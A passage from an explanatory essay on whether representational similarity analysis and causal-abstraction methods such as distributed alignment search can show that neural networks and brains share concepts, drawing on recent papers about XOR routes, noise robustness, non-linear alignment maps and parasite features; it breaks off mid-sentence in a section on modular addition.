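Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used the weaker signal. They computed the average difference between states with and without the hard feature, then shifted states by adding or subtracting a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every input and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged, unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature also took a smaller shift than reversing answers about the easy one, as expected if the hard feature accounts for less of the variance.

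The imbalance produces strange RSA results. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from networks trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. In another comparison, where each network learned two features, networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

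The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The rest of the explanation is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. The simplest case is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. The earlier category "small bird or large fish" is an example, because the sparrow is a bird and not large, while the shark is large and not a bird. A network can compute it by either of two routes:

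- **Route 1:** check whether the animal is a bird or large (or both), check that it isn't a large bird, and require both.
- **Route 2:** check whether it is a small bird, check whether it is a large fish, and accept either.

| Animal | Route 1: (bird or large, not a large bird) | Route 2: (small bird, large fish) | In the category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Shark | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |
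| Eagle | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| Trout | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | No |

Route 1 gives the sparrow and the shark the same state, so it loses the difference between them. Route 2 keeps that difference but loses the one between the eagle and the trout, so no function, linear or nonlinear, can fully translate either route's states into the other's.

The two routes have the lowest possible RSA score, although they give the same answer for every animal. In Route 1, the sparrow and the shark are the closest pair (distance 0), the eagle and the trout are the furthest apart (√2), and the other four pairs are at distance 1. Route 2 swaps the closest and furthest pairs and keeps the other distances the same, so the rank correlation is −1 if tied pairs share their average rank. Network A from the first example, which records only whether an animal is a bird and whether it is large, scores 0 with each route.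 So two systems that compute the same category can have a lower RSA score with each other than with a system that doesn't compute it.

Lampinen and colleagues used networks with more units and a harder version of the problem, with four inputs instead of two. To test whether having multiple ways to compute the answer mattered, they counted all the variance that depended in any way on the four relevant inputs. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap between the features vanished, but it remained large when they trained both features at once.

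The bias doesn't always favor easy features. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. Moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, eventually produced a slight bias toward the hard feature when combined with a common training procedure called Adam. In these cases too, the amount of variance a feature takes up is a poor guide to how much the network uses it.

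### Computing on encrypted data

The two routes to XOR differ in their intermediate steps. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, where two computations correspond step by step and the geometry can still be unrecognizable. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result of each step gives what the same step would have produced on the original data.

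A toy version uses a secret odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, one adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt the result, one divides by 101 and takes the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0.

- 1 could become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
- On another occasion, 1 could become 1 + 2 + 1,212 = 1,215.
- 0 could become 0 + 4 + 404 = 408.

Adding two encrypted bits computes their XOR. The sum 714 + 408 = 1,122 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by the secret number, which is odd, so the answer is 1. The sum 714 + 1,215 = 1,929 leaves a remainder of 10, which is even, so the answer is 0. A computer can do the addition without having the secret number. Numbers this small would be easy to crack, but full versions of the scheme can carry out much longer calculations securely.

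The distances between encrypted numbers reveal almost nothing about what the numbers stand for. The two encrypted versions of 1 are 501 apart, while 714 and 408, which stand for different values, are only 306 apart. Two computers could run the same program with different secret numbers, and neither representational similarity analysis nor a linear probe would be likely to detect what they have in common. Someone with both secret numbers could translate every state exactly, but a map that requires those numbers is very different from the weighted sum a linear probe computes. Whether the two computers share representations therefore depends on which alignment maps one allows.

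Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces it. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that brains and trained networks end up with simpler formats partly because they need to be efficient.

### The same outputs from nearly any hidden states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much a network's hidden states can vary when its outputs are fixed. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, which turn an input **x** into a hidden state **W₁x** and then into an output **W₂W₁x**.

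If we replace **W₁** with **QW₁** and **W₂** with **W₂Q⁻¹**, where **Q** is any invertible matrix, the hidden states change but the outputs don't, because **Q⁻¹Q** cancels. For example, stretching network A's size dimension by 10 changes the distances between its hidden states, but the outputs stay the same if the next layer divides that dimension by 10.

Many networks therefore solve a task equally well, and Braun and colleagues sort them into four overlapping groups. "Size" here means the sum of the squared entries.

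| Group of solutions | What they keep as small as possible | Table of similarities between items |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Only the training error | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Also the size of the overall map **W₂W₁** | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Also the combined size of the hidden states and the output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Also the combined size of all the weights | Fixed by the training data |

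To show how much the hidden states can vary in the first two groups, the researchers used a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a family-tree-like hierarchy. They found a perfect solution whose hidden states, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. In the last two groups, the hidden states can only be rotated or reflected, which leaves every distance between them unchanged.

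The researchers tracked RSA scores as networks wandered randomly among the solutions to a task, which changed their weights but not their performance. Scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even between two networks that computed the same function. Scores among minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm networks stayed constant, but a network of one type still matched a network of the other imperfectly on the same task. Predicting one network's hidden states from another's with a linear map was also unreliable. How well it worked depended mainly on which groups the networks came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

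A network's hidden geometry can also stay the same while its function changes. Replacing only **W₂** leaves every hidden state unchanged but can make the network perform an entirely different task.

### Why noise matters

If a network can do the same task with nearly any geometry, it is puzzling that representations in separately trained networks so often resemble each other and those in brains. Braun and colleagues propose that robustness to noise partly explains this, but only when the noise is in the weights.

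A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show why. Suppose it has to copy its input, so its two weights must satisfy *ab* = 1. If noise *e* disturbs the input, the output is *ab*(*x* + *e*) = *x* + *e*, and the error is the same whatever the weights are. But if noise *e*₁ and *e*₂ disturbs the weights, then for an input of 1 the output is

(*a* + *e*₁)(*b* + *e*₂) = 1 + *ae*₂ + *be*₁ + *e*₁*e*₂

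If the two noise terms are independent, average to zero and have variance σ², the average squared error is (*a*² + *b*²)σ² + σ⁴. When the noise is small, this is about 2σ² for *a* = *b* = 1 and about 100σ², fifty times as much, for *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. The only other choice as good as *a* = *b* = 1 is *a* = *b* = −1, which reflects the hidden states without changing the distances between them.

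Braun and colleagues prove the general version for their linear networks. Robustness to noise in the inputs requires a least-squares solution, which leaves the geometry almost unconstrained. Good performance on new data doesn't fix the geometry either. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because it requires a minimum representation-norm solution.

Networks with activation functions have similar freedom. The researchers trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then altered it so that its hidden states for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its classification of any image in the training set. In other networks, they made changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding hidden units with outgoing weights of zero. These networks generally lost accuracy faster when noise disturbed their weights. For example,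 noise can make an added unit's outgoing weights nonzero, so that the unit begins to affect the output.

Some of this freedom disappears if later stages must use a representation for it to count. Unused units would then be excluded, however much they changed the RSA score. But the stretched version of network A has no unused units, and its geometry still differs from the original's. It also has a perfect linear match with the original, and its next layer compensates for the stretch. The two share their representations by the standard of the sufficiency argument, so RSA is stricter here than the argument requires.

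### Whether fitting picks out the right model

Fitted linear maps, like those in the odd-one-out study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, get around differences of scale, but they can make very different networks score almost equally well. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the network that predicts best after fitting is also the right one. With real people nobody knows the right answer, so they simulated experiments in which they did:

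1. Take 20 image networks and fit a linear map for each, using 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices.
2. Pick one fitted network and let it generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show.
3. Fit new maps for all 20 networks to the artificial choices, starting from scratch.
4. Test which network best predicts artificial choices about new pictures.

If the method works, it should identify the network that generated the choices. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The method was right less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices for fitting, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million.

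The mistakes were systematic. One version of OpenAI's CLIP often won when another network had generated the choices. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the success rate leveled off at about 70%. The winner had the same kind of training as the true source 73.7% of the time and the same kind of architecture 70.3% of the time, so it was no better a guide to these broader properties.

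The fitting seems largely responsible. It moved all 20 geometries toward the human one, and networks that it changed a lot were harder to identify afterward. Less flexible maps made the right network easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. A researcher who chooses the method with the best predictions will therefore tend to choose one that is bad at telling networks apart.

These percentages apply to one task and one set of networks, and Avitan and Golan caution that brain recordings may behave differently. The simulation was easier than a real experiment in one respect, because the system that produced the choices was always among the candidates. In a real experiment, that system is a human brain, which is not one of the candidates.

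### What similarity comparisons can still show

A score alone, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether two systems compute in the same way. Defenders of these methods can accept this and still make substantial claims for them. Dujmović and colleagues say that their results undermine certain conclusions people draw from RSA, but not RSA itself.

One defense is that geometry indicates what information later stages can easily decode. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several common similarity measures can be expressed in terms of how well linear decoders perform on the two systems. If the next layer or brain area works roughly like a linear decoder, similar geometry means that similar information is readily available to it. The pixel networks are consistent with this claim about what a later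 stage could use. As long as the image contained the patch, the eight categories were available in similar form to decoders reading the monkey's neurons and the network's units.

Two theoretical results from 2026 go further, but they depend on how one defines similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as similarity on the task of reconstructing the input, which is a much more demanding standard than a high RSA score on a few hundred photographs. Systems that meet it are also similar on every task whose answer the input determines. The reverse doesn't hold, because two systems can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details, as the two XOR routes do.

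*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to the question of process. It measures how badly a linear map predicts each network's states from the other's, and proves that, under certain assumptions, this error limits how far apart the correct explanations of the two networks can be. One assumption is that a fixed procedure condenses each network's activity into a representation, and that differences between implementations count only if they remain in that representation. This is reasonable if the procedure keeps everything that matters to the computation, but researchers comparing a network with a brain usually want to find out whether it does.

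Lampinen and colleagues argue that the features that dominate a network's geometry are often real parts of its computation. The network trained on both features looked like the networks trained on only the easy one because it was also doing their task. Similarity comparisons can miss the rest of what a network does, which may be more complicated and interesting. Experiments that alter internal states don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually choose what to alter with the same tools, which favor strong signals.

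Better test items would help with the confounds. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on more varied sets of pictures and changing one suspected feature at a time. Avitan and Golan suggest picking images for which the candidate networks give different answers. The cat with elephant skin, for example, would distinguish networks that rely on shape from those that rely on texture.

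## Matching causal roles through interventions

Similarity comparisons rely only on observing a network's states. To learn how a network gets from one state to the next, researchers can change a state and see what follows. They write down a simple algorithm, make corresponding changes to it and to the network, and check whether the effects also correspond. If they always do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this relation to define what it takes for a brain or a network to implement an algorithm.

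Matching causal roles through interventions compares a network's upstream computation with a procedure that a person could follow, so it seems to test something that distances between representations can't. But the result depends heavily on how researchers translate between the network and that procedure.

### A circuit that compares two pairs

In one version of a task from the psychologist David Premack, a participant sees two shapes and two faces and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees can do this if they first get some help from explicit symbols, but other primates have not succeeded. Some psychologists concluded that the task requires a mind that works with symbols.

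An obvious procedure is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues write it as a causal model, which consists of variables and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. The four inputs *A*₁ to *A*₄ are each 0 or 1, and the remaining rules are:

- *B*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, and 0 otherwise (do the shapes match?)
- *B*₂ = 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, and 0 otherwise (do the faces match?)
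- *C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, and 0 otherwise (the answer)

An intervention replaces a variable's rule, usually with a fixed value, and leaves the other rules unchanged. In an interchange intervention, the fixed value is the value the variable would have under a different input. The base is the input being run, and the source is the input that supplies the value.

| | Inputs | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
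| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with *B*₁ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The base and source inputs both give "no", but the intervention gives "yes", so a system can't pass this test by repeating its answer to either input.

Geiger and colleagues also build a small network by hand that does the task. Its first four units compute *r*(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *r*(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *r*(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and *r*(*x*₄ − *x*₃), where *r* is the rectifier. The first two units are equal exactly when the first two shapes match, so together they play the role of *B*₁. The four units have values (1, 0, 0, 0) on the base input and (0, 0, 1, 0) on the source input. Copying the first two values from the source into the base produces (0, 0, 0, 0), and the later layers output "yes", as the circuit does.

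For the circuit to be a causal abstraction of the network, this agreement has to hold for every intervention on the circuit's variables. Let *L* be the network, *H* the circuit and *i* an intervention on the network. Let τ translate the network's values into the circuit's values, and let ω translate interventions. The condition is

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as intervening on the circuit.

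### Swapping part of a distributed state

In the hand-built network, each variable of the circuit has its own units. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units and use each unit for several variables, so copying a single unit would transfer only part of the intended variable, along with parts of others.

Network B from the invented animal example shows the problem. Its states are (1, 4) for the sparrow, (2, 3) for the eagle and (1, 2) for the shark. Suppose we want to give the shark the sparrow's value for *bird* while keeping the shark's size, which should produce a large bird, the eagle. Copying the first unit from the sparrow changes nothing, and copying the second turns the shark's state into the sparrow's.

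An alignment map solves this by translating the state before the swap. If *s* = *u* + *v* and *t* = *v* − *u*, the shark becomes (3, 1) and the sparrow becomes (5, 3). Copying only the sparrow's *s* into the shark gives (5, 1), which translates back to *u* = 2 and *v* = 3, the values for the eagle. Apart from a change of scale, this map is a rotation by 45 degrees.

With real networks nobody knows the right map beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds one by training it:

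1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables and a layer of the network. Decide how many of the translated numbers will stand for the variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary invertible map, traditionally a rotation.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and translate both states.
4. Copy the variable's numbers from the source into the base, translate the result back, and let the later layers finish.
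5. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same interchange.
6. Adjust the map by gradient descent so that the network's answer comes closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. Repeat with many pairs, then test the map on new pairs. The share of answers that agree with the algorithm is the interchange accuracy.

Researchers had already applied this method to a network that learned Premack's task from examples. They found no separate groups of units for *B*₁ and *B*₂, but they could find the circuit just by rotating the states of a layer. This suggests that a network trained only to give correct answers had learned the procedure that psychologists had proposed for people.

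### A circuit that computes the answer early

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task:

- *D*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, and 0 otherwise
- *D*₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs
- *C* = *D*₂

This circuit computes the answer one step early and passes it on unchanged, and no later stage uses *D*₁. Ordinary interchange interventions distinguish it from the first circuit. With the same base and source as before, (*D*₁, *D*₂) is (0, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. Copying *D*₁, *D*₂ or both from the source leaves the answer at "no", whereas copying *B*₁ in the first circuit changes it to "yes".

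But a simple recoding turns the second circuit into the first. It keeps *D*₁ as *B*₁, and sets *B*₂ to 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂ and to 0 otherwise.

| (*D*₁, *D*₂) | Recoded as (*B*₁, *B*₂) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

No two rows share a result, so the recoding is invertible and can serve as an alignment map. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 0). Copying the source's first number into the base gives (1, 1), which translates back to *D*₁ = 1 and *D*₂ = 1, and the circuit now answers "yes". Fixing *B*₁ at 1 for all inputs would mean fixing *D*₁ at 1 and giving *D*₂ a new rule that checks only whether the faces match.

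Whether the two circuits carry out the same process depends on whether we accept this recoding. In its favor, we can use the recoded second circuit to work out correctly what the first would do under any change, and we can change the recoded *B*₁ without disturbing *B*₂. For these reasons, Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the first, though they doubt that this explains much.

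There are better reasons to count these as two processes. Removing *D*₁ from the second circuit changes none of its answers, but removing *B*₁ from the first leaves it unable to do the task. If a representation has to affect later stages, *D*₁ does not represent whether the shapes match. There is also no single variable in the second circuit that indicates whether the faces match. The recoding derives this by comparing *D*₁ with *D*₂, which the circuit itself never does.

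*D*₂ has to get the answer from four inputs, and it might do so by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces and then comparing the two results. A more detailed model of *D*₂ would then contain the first circuit, so the conclusion also depends on how finely the causal model describes the system.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that, for abstraction in general, agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, requires a separate block of the network for each variable. The hand-built network meets this standard, but the second circuit meets it only after recoding.

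### Any algorithm for any network

The recoding of the second circuit is a short rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an alignment map can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
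2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads clearly to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for some language models in theory but seems to hold in practice. The theorem doesn't cover every value that someone could force on a unit, but it does cover interchange interventions, which are what researchers normally use.

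As a small example of how the proof works, suppose a network that solves Premack's task has a layer with two units. Each of the 16 possible inputs is a string of four binary digits, which we can read as a number from 0 to 15. The base input 1, 0, 1, 1 is then number 11, and the source input 0, 0, 1, 0 is number 2.

The map can translate the state for input *k* into the pair (*k*, *k*). Each number identifies the whole input, so a table can supply the value of any variable in any algorithm. Copying the first number from the source into the base gives (2, 11), a pair that no input produces. For each of the 256 − 16 = 240 such mixed pairs, we work out the algorithm's answer and have the map translate the pair back into an unused state that leads the network to that answer.

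The first circuit requires "yes" for (2, 11) if the first number stands for *B*₁, while the second requires "no", the source's answer, if it stands for *D*₂. The map can provide either answer without any change to the network. It always has unused states available, because any state that clearly leads to an answer has infinitely many others around it that lead to the same answer. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

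A map like this performs the algorithm's computation itself. Whoever builds the map has to work out every answer beforehand, as the programmers of Block's machine do.

The theorem strengthens an argument made by the philosophers Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 that simple definitions of implementation are trivial, because they let physical systems count as running programs far too easily. The theorem shows that, for neural networks, a definition based on cause and effect has the same problem unless it also limits the translation. Many philosophers had expected such a definition to avoid the problem.

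### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones, which were small invertible neural networks.

The first experiments used three-layer networks that had learned Premack's task with over 99% accuracy. Interchange accuracy for the first circuit dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex map reached over 80% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would be right about half the time.

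One algorithm copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. A non-linear map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it was apparently too complicated to learn.

The next experiment tested the Pythia family of language models on a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

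With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialized models of every size. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that a model can do the task. The match was worse for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because their states had bunched together in a few directions.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the search on the largest model at different points in training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

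| Alignment map | Interchange accuracy as training proceeds |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly the same, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own skill and is close to perfect only at the end |

A match can be found even before training, but training makes it possible to find one with much simpler maps. This pattern held in most repeated training runs. In one exception, the model learned the task but even complex maps failed to produce a match, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map.

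### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. This restriction has some justification beyond convenience, because the next layer's weighted sums could easily use a variable that a linear map can isolate.

Sutter and colleagues tested this response on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task asks whether "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" is true, where *P*, *Q* and *R* each say whether two items match. The formula is equivalent to "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)", so two algorithms give the same answers using different intermediate variables. The researchers trained some networks to carry out one algorithm in their second layer and other networks to carry out the other, then looked for both algorithms.

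| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, rival algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*) | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| *Q* and (*P* or *R*) | About 100% | About 65% | Perfect for both |

Restricting the maps to linear ones gives the right result here, which non-linear maps can't do. This is good evidence for the restriction, though the training method favored it by placing the variables in fixed groups of units.

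Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to repeat a list of symbols by storing them in an "onion representation", where a vector's direction indicates the symbol and its length indicates the symbol's position. A linear map can't separate the positions. When they wrote, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model, but they did know of features that no single direction can capture.

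The encrypted computations discussed earlier are a more extreme case, since a researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss the match between them.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't carry out. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about English grammar. A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Someone proposes the absurd algorithm that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

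Suppose the model's state contains a number *n* that makes the verb "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The state also contains a unit *g* that is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but no later stage uses it. If *n* is −1 for both words, the states (*n*, *g*) are (−1, −1) for "man" and (−1, 1) for "woman".

A linear map can convert each state into (*g*, *n* − 2*g*), which gives (−1, 1) for "man" and (1, −3) for "woman". Copying the first number from "woman" into "man" produces (1, 1). Converting back gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 1 + 2 = 3, so the model now writes "are". The reverse swap gives *n* = −5, so the model still writes "is". Both results match the absurd algorithm, although gender never affects the verb in the model's normal operation.

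Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has two such directions and the inputs form tight enough clusters. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The second circuit for Premack's task has the same structure because its recoding uses the idle *D*₁ to change *D*₂.

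They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by an adjustable linear map on only two of the rotated numbers. In an unaltered language model, Pythia-1b, this was enough to make gender control the verb. With the same kind of map, they found a more believable variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which records whether the last digits of a sum require carrying a 1. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the intervention worked well once the two-dimensional map was added.

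To interpret the map, the researchers moved states to many points in the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. These two directions should coincide for a genuine feature, and they did for the match between a plural subject and a plural verb.

Removing the whole plane from the model's state lowered its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model barely needed the carry variable, even though the variable could control the answer. Networks sometimes compensate for damage.

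The carry case is less clear-cut than the grammar case, because a carry should change the answer by 10, whereas gender has nothing to do with whether a verb is singular. The claim of parasitism therefore depends on the geometry and the removal test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also note that the model could represent the carry in a non-linear form that their map missed.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues described interventions that activate a direction that is inactive on normal inputs, and they called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions doesn't by itself make an explanation false. This defense is harder to apply to parasite features, because both of their directions can be active in normal use and the mistake is joining them.

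### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but lower a match's score as the map gets more complex. The names task suggests why this might work. An 8-layer map was enough to match the algorithm to an untrained model, but a much simpler map was enough after training. A suitable penalty would favor the trained model.

It is difficult to decide how large the penalty for complexity should be. Untrained networks pass if the penalty is too small, and the onion representation fails if it is too large. Researchers who train probes faced the same choice and proposed several ways to limit or measure a probe's complexity, but never agreed on one.

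A penalty for complex maps also measures how easily an outside observer can find a variable, which may differ from how easily the network can use it. In the task with *P*, *Q* and *R*, the last two layers of networks that received only ordinary training matched "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" increasingly well under linear maps at first, then less well. Non-linear maps did well throughout. Sutter, Minder and colleagues hypothesize that the networks kept the algorithm but changed how they encoded it. A high penalty would make it look as though the algorithm had disappeared.

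Parasite features are an even bigger problem for the proposal to penalize flexible maps. The map used to find them adds a two-by-two matrix of weights to an ordinary rotation, so any penalty low enough to allow slightly flexible maps would also allow parasite features.

### Predicting new cases

In the small version of the proof, with its 240 mixed pairs, whoever builds the map must know every input in advance, so the map can't be applied to an input that is missing from the table. A researcher could therefore add the requirement that a match found on some inputs also hold on others.

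This requirement distinguished trained from untrained language models. In the original experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the training data, even the complex map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the complex map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The complex map's earlier perfect score on the untrained model had probably depended on memorized names.

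However, testing on new inputs of a familiar kind is not enough. The maps that did not distinguish "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" from "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)" had already passed a test on unseen items. The parasite features also worked on sentences and sums outside their training data. This is unsurprising, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" will often separate other masculine and feminine subjects too. Testing on new cases can reveal that a map is a memorized table, but a false algorithm can still pass if it relies on a regular feature of the network's states.

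Geiger and colleagues consider a more ambitious kind of prediction. Suppose a child has done Premack's task with shapes and faces, and we think she uses the first circuit. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows too, because she only has to feed a new distinction into the same comparison. If she fails, we would conclude that the relevant state never stood for sameness in general.

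There is some evidence that causal variables help predict how language models behave on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe work in which researchers used linear maps to locate the variables a model uses to judge whether a price lies between two others. These variables helped predict the model's behavior on variants of the task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tended to answer correctly when it processed the new input with the procedure it already used.

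This is a testable form of the evidential claim. The right map doesn't have to be linear or simple, as long as the match it reveals leads to correct predictions. The claim also gives a reason to prefer the first circuit to the second as an account of the child, since the second has no separate comparison of the faces for the arrows to replace. But a prediction can come true for the wrong reason, so it makes sense to combine such tests with others, such as removing the supposed variable to see whether the network depends on it.

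### Several algorithms for one network

Even with sensible maps, the search may find more than one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which different parts of a network could reproduce its behavior, and one part could have several interpretations. In the same experiments, several algorithms could match the same network under interventions, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of a network's states. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* likewise notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a fixed network and a fixed algorithm.

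Some of this variety is harmless. One algorithm can describe another in more detail, as "add the columns and carry" does for "add", and a network may store copies of the same variable in two places. Variety that comes from parasite features is more of a problem, because these features make a network match algorithms that misdescribe it.

When a network matches a circuit imperfectly, we also have to choose how to describe the mismatch. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the first circuit except that it treats one pair of different items as the same. We could say that it implements the circuit but misrepresents that pair. Or we could write the exception into the rule for *B*₂, which would fit the network perfectly but no longer count the exception as a mistake. We face the same choice when deciding whether someone has made a mistake in addition or is following a quus-like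 rule. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may be the better explanation if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if simpler descriptions generally predict better.

Non-uniqueness is a serious problem for the constitutive claim when "process" means upstream computation. If a concept requires the same algorithm, and a network matches several algorithms under equally acceptable maps, there may be no definite answer to whether the network has the concept. The same could be true of a brain, because researchers can compare it with an algorithm only through a map they choose. A defender of the constitutive claim would have to say which maps count and give a reason beyond convenience. The evidential claim is easier to defend. It matters which algorithm the network runs only if the algorithms lead to different predictions, and researchers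 can then test a case where they differ.

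## When two ways of adding count as the same algorithm

Requiring two systems to share their upstream computation means little until we can say when two computations are the same. Pylyshyn's answer depends on a system's basic operations, but a child and a neural network may have none in common. The question is hard to settle even for two children adding 36 and 59. The first adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1 and then adds the tens. The second adds 30 and 50, adds 6 and 9, and then adds 80 and 15. Whether their methods count as the same depends on how closely we look.

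| What we describe | First child | Second child | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| How they split the problem | Tens and ones | Tens and ones | Yes |
| Where they start | Ones | Tens | No |
| What they remember after the first step | 5 ones and a carried 1 | 80 | No |

Every row is accurate, so we can't say whether the children use the same algorithm until we choose a level of detail. Anyone who thinks a shared concept requires a shared process has to make that choice and defend it.

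### Adding on a circle

Small networks are useful for studying the problem because researchers can examine all their weights. A common task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. With a modulus of 59, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 36 + 30 gives 7, because 66 − 59 = 7.

Networks that learn this task often place the numbers around a circle. They represent a number *t* as the point (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. If *k* = 1, neighboring numbers are about 6.1° apart, so 36 is at 219.7°, the point (−0.770, −0.638), and 30 is at 183.1°, the point (−0.999, −0.053).

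Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to get from these points to 7. The clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

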